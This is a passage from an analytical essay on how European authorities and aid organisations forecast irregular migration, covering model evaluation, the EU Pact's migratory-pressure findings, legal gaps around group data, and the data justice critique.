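The half-year averages produced the main results, from 30 out of 32 on the Western Mediterranean route down to 19 on the Western Balkan one. But the researchers calculated these "expert" judgements from the crossings that actually took place in the period they were forecasting. Real analysts would have had to estimate these averages in advance, and some would have been wrong. On the Western Balkan route, just rounding the correct answer cut the hits to 10. The researchers explain this openly. Their test shows how well the model works with good advice, but whether analysts can give such advice remains untested.

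The 32 tests are also weaker evidence than 32 independent tests would be, because their periods overlap. Each 12-month period starts one month after the last, so neighbouring periods share 11 months, and the 43 months of test data contain only three full years that do not overlap. The average errors, which are 4% or less in the main test, also need care, because Bosco and colleagues measured each error from the nearest end of the forecast range and counted it as zero if the true figure fell inside. If a forecast were 10,000 to 30,000 and 31,000 people crossed, the error would be 1,000, although the middle of the range was 11,000 too low.

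Crossings were hard to forecast on routes where conditions changed. On the West African route, they rose after 2020 to up to a hundred times their earlier level, so the network had almost no examples of such numbers. An analyst can enter a value above 1 to raise the forecast above anything in the record, but the forecast then depends heavily on the analyst. On the Western Balkan route, crossings more than doubled in 2021, rose by another 136% in 2022 and then fell in 2023, possibly because of tighter border controls. To forecast that fall, the model's users would have had to predict what governments would do.

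Outsiders cannot check the official projection properly because the European Commission, in *The European Annual Asylum and Migration Report (2025)*, classified the document with the details for 2026. The public part included a forecast of a further fall in illegal arrivals, according to EMN Belgium's *European Commission launches first Annual Migration Management Cycle*. The direction was initially right, as crossings fell by more than a third in the first half of 2026, The Brussels Times reported in *EU lists nations under migratory pressure as illegal crossings decline sharply* (2026). But crossings had already fallen by 35% in the year to June 2025, so a guess that the trend would continue would also have been right.

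*Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (Zens and Bijak, 2026), a newer study, suggests that such simple guesses are hard to improve on over short periods. Zens and Bijak forecast monthly applications in all 27 EU countries from past applications alone, without tweets, searches or satellite data. Their model starts from each country's current level and lets it drift at random, with some shocks that hit many countries at once and occasional very large jumps. Recent levels held much of the useful information, and no version of the model was best for every country, period and purpose. Zens and Bijak warn that richer data are costly to keep up to date and hard to measure consistently across countries, though they did not show that such data are worthless.

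Zens and Bijak also object to single-number forecasts. They estimate how likely each possible number of applications is, because too few beds can cause a humanitarian emergency, while too many usually just cost money for a while. If a missing bed does four times as much harm as an empty one, a planner should prepare for a level that applications have only a one in five chance of exceeding. Somebody has to choose that ratio, and a finance ministry and a refugee charity would probably choose different ones.

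## How forecasts and their sellers shape what is governed

Taylor and Meissner conclude by describing a feedback loop in which a product strengthens the policy that created demand for it. Firms win contracts by adapting their methods to the customer's aims, so a firm whose product cast doubt on those aims would presumably lose to a competitor whose product served them.

The product's categories become hard to contest once an agency has bought it. If a Syrian woman's lawyer suspects that software has misread her tweets, the lawyer has no published definition to challenge. Taylor and Meissner think public debate then also shifts towards national and economic security and away from poverty, equality and who needs protection. They add that a state that leaves these definitions to a contractor distances itself from its duty to protect the people within its borders.

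Taylor and Meissner believe that statistical offices behave differently, because an office can just as easily describe the same migrant as a person in danger. They write that the loop is "particular to the involvement of commercial actors". This claim can be tested, because public bodies also make forecasts.

### Why demand survives weak results

Angenendt, Koch and Tjaden (2023), in *Predicting Irregular Migration*, asked why European authorities kept investing in forecasts of little practical use. They spoke to 26 people from German ministries, EU bodies, research consortia and aid organisations who planned, made or used forecasts. At the time, none of the new tools for predicting arrivals in the EU was ready for use.

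The reasons given for investing in migration forecasts had little to do with accuracy. A forecast can justify a decision that a minister has already made, and paying for one gives an impression of control. A ministry with its own numbers has an advantage over rival ministries. The aid organisations Danish Refugee Council and Save the Children said openly that they had built forecasting tools partly to raise money. According to Angenendt and colleagues, Frontex uses its information on irregular migration to win support for its expansion.

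This partly supports the feedback claim, because it explains how even a poor forecast could strengthen a policy. But most of the organisations that benefit in these examples are public bodies or charities, which compete for money and attention as firms do. Taylor and Meissner may be right that competition shapes forecasts, but they confine the effect to commerce, which may be a mistake.

Angenendt and colleagues write that public administrations often lack the technical skill to build forecasting tools, so they may leave important design decisions to IT companies. They also suggest that a growing supply of forecasts may increase demand for them and draw more attention to migration as a security problem, though they give no example of the latter effect.

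They also found that ministries rarely had the staff or time to digest forecasts, and that there was no established procedure for using the results in decisions. This weakens the claim that forecasts steer policy, though a politician can still cite a forecast that had no influence on the decision. They also reject the claim that Europe lacked information in 2015. There were plenty of signs that more people would leave Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey for the EU, but politicians paid too little attention to them.

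The study has limits as evidence about motives. Angenendt and colleagues do not say how many of the 26 gave each explanation, and some officials were describing the behaviour of rival ministries. Germany's development ministry, which funded the research, also had an interest in the study's recommendation to spend more on forecasts for emergency relief and development work, though that recommendation may still be right.

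### The yearly forecast under EU law

The EU's Asylum and Migration Management Regulation of 2024, part of the Pact on Migration and Asylum, is a harder test for the feedback claim because its central forecast has no commercial seller. Alongside its yearly report and projection, the European Commission decides which member states are under "migratory pressure", at risk of it, or in a "significant migratory situation" that may entitle them to contribute less.

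Countries under pressure can draw on a Solidarity Pool, to which the others contribute by taking in asylum applicants, paying money or sending practical help. The Pact commits them to relocating at least 30,000 people a year or providing €600 million, according to Agence Europe's *Pact on Migration and Asylum*.

The projection builds on the JRC's forecast of "illegal border crossings", as Frontex counts them. Bosco and colleagues write that the yearly report informs the findings of pressure and the proposal for the pool.

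The projection seems to have mattered little to the findings of pressure in the first cycle, in November 2025. The European Commission found that Greece, Cyprus, Italy and Spain were under pressure, and the reasons it gave were all based on July 2024 to June 2025. Greece had the most border crossings and asylum applications relative to its population and economy. Italy and Spain had each received about 40% of the almost 97,000 people brought ashore after sea rescues. The projection had a more explicit role in working out how much help these countries would need in 2026.

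The official vocabulary still fits Taylor and Meissner's description, because it describes the receiving country as "at risk". Officials also use counts of people who were themselves in danger to measure strain on the state. At the EU's eastern border, most of the people recorded as crossing illegally were Ukrainians who entered Romania and asked for temporary protection. The Commission also listed nearly 32,000 Greek decisions to grant international protection among the signs of pressure on Greece.

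A country can be under strain without being in danger, however. One that protects 32,000 people needs housing and staff, and a finding that it is under pressure can bring it both. But the contributions that follow such a finding can also pay for border management, or for projects outside the EU to reduce irregular arrivals and increase returns.

The Commission also used the projection to praise its own policy, attributing the fall it expected in 2026 partly to cooperation with countries of origin and transit, stronger borders and action against smugglers. The JRC's model cannot support this explanation because its inputs include none of these policies. The experts who advise on each route may have had good reasons to expect a fall, but the forecast is not evidence of what would cause it. This resembles the political use of numbers that Angenendt and colleagues describe, although no company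 was involved.

The second cycle began on 6 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches second Annual Migration Management Cycle* (2026). Although crossings had kept falling, the Commission again found the same four countries under pressure. The Brussels Times reported that the number of countries at risk rose from 12 to 15. The reasons included asylum applications, protection for Ukrainians and the possibility that hostile states would use migration as a weapon, so the official assessment of risk depends on more than the number of crossings. On 3 December, national ministers reached a political agreement on the pool for 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Pact on migration and asylum* (2026).

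The process is also less open than Taylor and Meissner's contrast between firms and statistical offices suggests. The JRC scientists published their method, but the Commission kept confidential both years' proposals for the size of the pool and the details of the projection for 2026.

The risk view can therefore persist without a market, because officials wrote it into law and public scientists measure the risk. Taylor and Meissner can reply that their loop begins with "an existing policy vision", which firms may well reinforce where they win contracts. But the loop would continue without the vendors, because it is not particular to commercial actors.

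### Harm to groups, and the limits of the law

Taylor and Meissner call this "a political problem, not one of data protection, privacy or data ethics". Privacy rules mainly protect people from being identified. Suppose a border force closes a crossing because an anonymous count shows phones moving north. A family with a good claim to asylum is now stuck on the wrong side, and better privacy protection would not help them, because nobody has read their messages or learned their names. Parliaments and courts should decide whether a state may close a crossing because of a forecast.

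*Migration information infrastructures* (2024), a later paper by Taylor and Meissner for migration researchers, draws on work about armed conflict to clarify the danger. Someone who wants to attack an ethnic group needs to know where the group is, and names help little with that. Governments can also change, so data that a friendly authority collected may end up with a hostile one.

EU data protection law covers information about an identified or identifiable person and excludes anonymous information. If a phone company has properly anonymised its count, the family at the crossing has no personal data in it to inspect or correct.

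The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, leaves a similar gap. Its list of high-risk systems includes software that authorities use to assess the risk posed by a particular person, such as the risk of irregular migration. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to add forecasts of how many people will arrive, but the final law left them out. Their makers therefore do not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as checking the quality of the data and arranging human oversight.

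Angenendt and colleagues had warned during the negotiations that lawmakers were largely ignoring data about groups. They wanted data protection to cover this data and proposed a technical body to evaluate new forecasting tools, since no independent institution then had the authority to do so. They feared harms including the closure of crossings to asylum seekers and racism against particular nationalities.

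Privacy law is still more useful than Taylor and Meissner's sentence implies. Their 2024 paper treats the European Data Protection Supervisor's 2019 action against EASO's social media monitoring as a sign that the regulator has begun to pursue violations of group privacy. But the regulator objected that EASO lacked a clear legal basis for collecting and storing the posts. On that reasoning, it can stop a forecast that depends on people's messages but not one built from Frontex's monthly totals.

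Although Taylor and Meissner set data protection law aside, one of the models they recommend is a proposed reform of it, the "right to reasonable inference" put forward by the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt. This right would let people challenge computer-generated conclusions about them as well as the data used. The idea is promising, but it would have to apply to conclusions about groups to help the family at the crossing.

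### Forecasts for aid

Ana Beduschi, a scholar of human rights law, is more hopeful about big data. Taylor and Meissner summarise her 2018 article as suggesting that big data could help benevolent states and aid organisations find out what migrants need and protect them from danger. They reply that data can protect migrants only if the people using it start from the dangers migrants face and treat them as people with rights and choices of their own. They add that arguments like Beduschi's tend to overlook who pays for the analysis, which is commercially viable because of demand from migration control.

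Some cases support Beduschi's view. During the Somali famine of 2011, aid organisations were unprepared to house and feed the people who fled to neighbouring countries. When another famine threatened in 2017, UNHCR started Project Jetson, a machine-learning model of displacement. According to Angenendt and colleagues, two years later it could accurately predict arrivals in 11 of Somalia's 18 regions, though its main purpose was to test the method. UNHCR also worked with UN Global Pulse, the United Nations' data initiative, to estimate how many Venezuelans would enter Brazil when the border reopened after the pandemic, and how much housing they would need.

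The Danish Refugee Council forecasts displacement in 26 countries one to three years ahead and uses the results to plan its work. A second model forecasts displacement three or four months ahead in 15 regions of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. Angenendt and colleagues think aid forecasts have more practical value than the European ones, partly because they are usually narrower in scope and cover a smaller area.

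The Council had also planned to predict where displaced people would go. It dropped that part because it feared that others would misuse the results, and it now forecasts only how many people will leave their homes. Leaving out destinations reduces that risk because a border force learns less about who might be coming, while an organisation can still judge where food and shelter may run short.

These projects meet Taylor and Meissner's first condition fairly well, at least in starting from people's needs. They are also a partial answer to the objection about money. Sweden's foreign ministry paid for the Council's larger model and IBM gave technical support, so funding doesn't have to come from migration control. But a donor government chose to pay, and the displaced people had no comparable power over the design. Technical staff at the IOM also worried that governments would use such findings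 for control and deterrence. For example, a forecast that many people will flee northern Mali could help an aid agency stock a camp, but it could also give a European government a reason to pay for more patrols.

The dispute over EUMigraTool shows how hard it is to separate the two uses. ITFlows, an EU-funded research consortium that ran from 2020 to 2023, developed the tool to help charities and local authorities receive and integrate asylum seekers. One part predicts how many will arrive in the EU, and the other analyses sources such as Twitter for signs of social tension over migration.

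In September 2022 a group of individuals and civil society organisations called for the tool's immediate withdrawal. They argued that it was irresponsible to develop such technology without adequate legal protections, because authorities could use it to support abuses such as push-backs, in which guards illegally force people back across a border. The consortium rejected the criticism, saying the tool had a clearly defined purpose.

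The reply fairly describes what the makers intended, but it gives little assurance about later users. Both the Commission and Frontex had shown interest in wider uses. The consortium refused, but it needed further funding, and its existing money came from an EU programme for security research. Taylor and Meissner describe much the same kind of pressure, although the makers resisted it here. The critics were warning of possible abuse, and Angenendt and colleagues report no push-back that used the tool. Withdrawing it would also have done harm if it helped a town prepare enough beds. The consortium could not adopt the Danish Refugee Council's solution, because a tool for European reception services has to predict arrivals in Europe.

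The aid projects show that forecasting does not have to treat migrants as a danger. They are a weaker answer to Taylor and Meissner's point about who pays for forecasting in Europe, where the security budget funded even a project with humanitarian aims.

### Data justice and its difficulties

Taylor and Meissner's proposed alternative is *data justice*, meaning fairness in how people are made visible, represented and treated through data about them. In *What Is Data Justice?* (2017), Taylor divided it into visibility, engagement with technology and non-discrimination.

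Visibility includes being counted when it helps and staying unseen when it does not help. People in a camp may want an aid agency to know how many meals they need without a border force knowing which road they will take. Engagement with technology means having a say in whether and how to use it, and sharing in its benefits. Refugees have little of this now, because it is unclear whether they can keep their data out of a forecasting model or get redress if the model harms them. Non-discrimination means being able to challenge unfair treatment, for instance when software treats posts in Arabic as a warning sign.

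Taylor and Meissner connect this with the autonomy of migration, since a fair system has to leave room for migrants' own account of what they are doing. They also use *superdiversity*, the idea that migration produces differences too numerous and too entangled to fit a few fixed categories. Two Syrians in the same German town may differ in legal status, schooling, family ties and reasons for leaving, and a rule about residence permits may matter more to them than their nationality. Taylor and Meissner would study such differences by combining new data with existing statistics and theory, and would treat migrants as part of society instead of as an approaching threat.

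This would probably produce better research, but it is less clear how a reception agency should use it, because the agency still needs a number to decide how many beds to rent. More detail can also make surveillance more precise, as Taylor and Meissner recognise when they warn that detailed data may create more moral and political problems than they solve. Their example of a different use of social media data, given in an endnote, is an exhibition piece that raises questions about how certain such knowledge can be, which does not help an agency decide how many beds it needs.

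Their 2024 paper introduces *migration information infrastructures*, the linked public and private systems that hold data analysts later reuse as migration statistics. Phone companies collect locations to bill customers, and satellites record environmental change. Mastercard holds data on cash payments to refugees. A company can therefore affect migration control without intending to, by selling or lending its data. Its business also shapes what researchers see. To earn advertising revenue, for example, Twitter chose which posts to make prominent, so an analyst who studies those posts is partly studying the company's choices.

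In *Migration information infrastructures*, Taylor and Meissner doubt that ethics guidelines can deal with this. Ethics reviewers usually ask how to do a project responsibly, and seldom whether to do it. Taylor and Meissner encountered the assumption that such work should go ahead when an editor asked them to write about the ethical issues in using large datasets on mobile populations. They also report that research projects collecting social media posts about migration passed ethics review before data protection authorities questioned the practice. Reviewers can consider the ethical questions settled once the form is complete, while the research helps create a market for the data.

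They would keep ethics reviews, but they also want researchers to find out who owns the data and who profits from them, and to challenge harmful systems through ordinary political means such as representation, the courts and social movements. This explanation is broader than the one in their 2020 article because it no longer depends on a firm selling a forecast to a border agency. It fits the Dutch pilot, which reused tweets and satellite images, but fits the JRC's border forecast less well because Frontex's counts were about border control from the start.
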